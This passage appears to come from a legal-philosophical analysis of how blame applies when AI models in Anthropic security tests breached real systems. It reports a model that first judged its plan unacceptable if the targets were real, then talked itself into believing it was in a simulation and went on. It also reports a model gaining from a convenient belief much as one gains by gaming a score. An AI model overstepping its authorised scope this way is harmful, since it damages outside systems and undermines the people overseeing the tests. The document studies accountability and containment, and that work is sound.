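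Claude Mythos 5 noticed early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and judged that this would be unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. If it genuinely believed this, it did not act knowingly under the Code. It was reckless if it still had some doubt while acting, and at most negligent if it had none. On negligence, Anthropic remarks that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths to which the model had to go that this was no longer just an exercise. Whoever sets the standard for a reasonable *model* has to decide whether an outdated sense of the current date is an excuse.

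The third model, an internal research version, also believed at first that its targets were simulated. When it concluded that one of them was real, it stopped. Its state of mind changed during the run, so a single grade for the whole run would be wrong. It committed no knowing breach after that point, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

Much of this evidence consists of reasoning that the models wrote as they worked. Perrier notes that it is often unclear whether such reasoning contributes to a model's decisions. An investigator would want to check whether it does, for example by changing the evidence that a target is real and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

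Even strict liability is not simple to apply. The breach by Mythos 5 happened only because automated systems elsewhere reacted to something the model had put online. The model's choice did not guarantee the breach, so [a]φ is false if φ is "a breach occurs", and the same is true with Broersen's next-state operator. The model's conduct could still count as a cause under a legal test of causation.

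Nothing in the published account suggests that the developer acted with purpose or knowledge. A finding of recklessness would depend on records that Anthropic has not published, such as a warning from an engineer that nobody had confirmed the test environment was isolated. A charge of negligence has more support. Anthropic itself lists checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including validating every route to the internet and monitoring the tests live. It had also switched off the usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

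The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and had identified all three cases by the next day. By Perrier's measure, a company arguably ought to have known a fact that it can find in its own records in two days. But the search was quick partly because Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. This argument also applies only to tests that Anthropic ran after the first breach.

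The innocent-agent doctrine does not close the gap here. The models acted on false information from their developer, as the wife in the poisoning case acted on her husband's deception, but Anthropic says it believed the information too. If that is correct, Anthropic, unlike the husband, did not know the information was false.

A rule against *knowingly* attacking real systems would have applied to Opus 4.7, at least in runs where it did not believe that the company was taking part. It would not have stopped Mythos 5, which had concluded that nothing was real. A model that scores points by finishing the exercise can gain as much from a convenient belief as the hospital robot gains from not reading a chart. A rule that required certainty that a target is simulated would have prevented the breaches, but it would also have ended most of the tests, because test environments often include realistic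 details and a model can seldom be sure. For future tests, Anthropic favours the more modest step of telling the model clearly which systems are in scope, which it thinks would probably have kept the models off the internet in the first place. To follow such a rule, a model has to know which systems are in scope, but it does not have to work out whether those systems are real.
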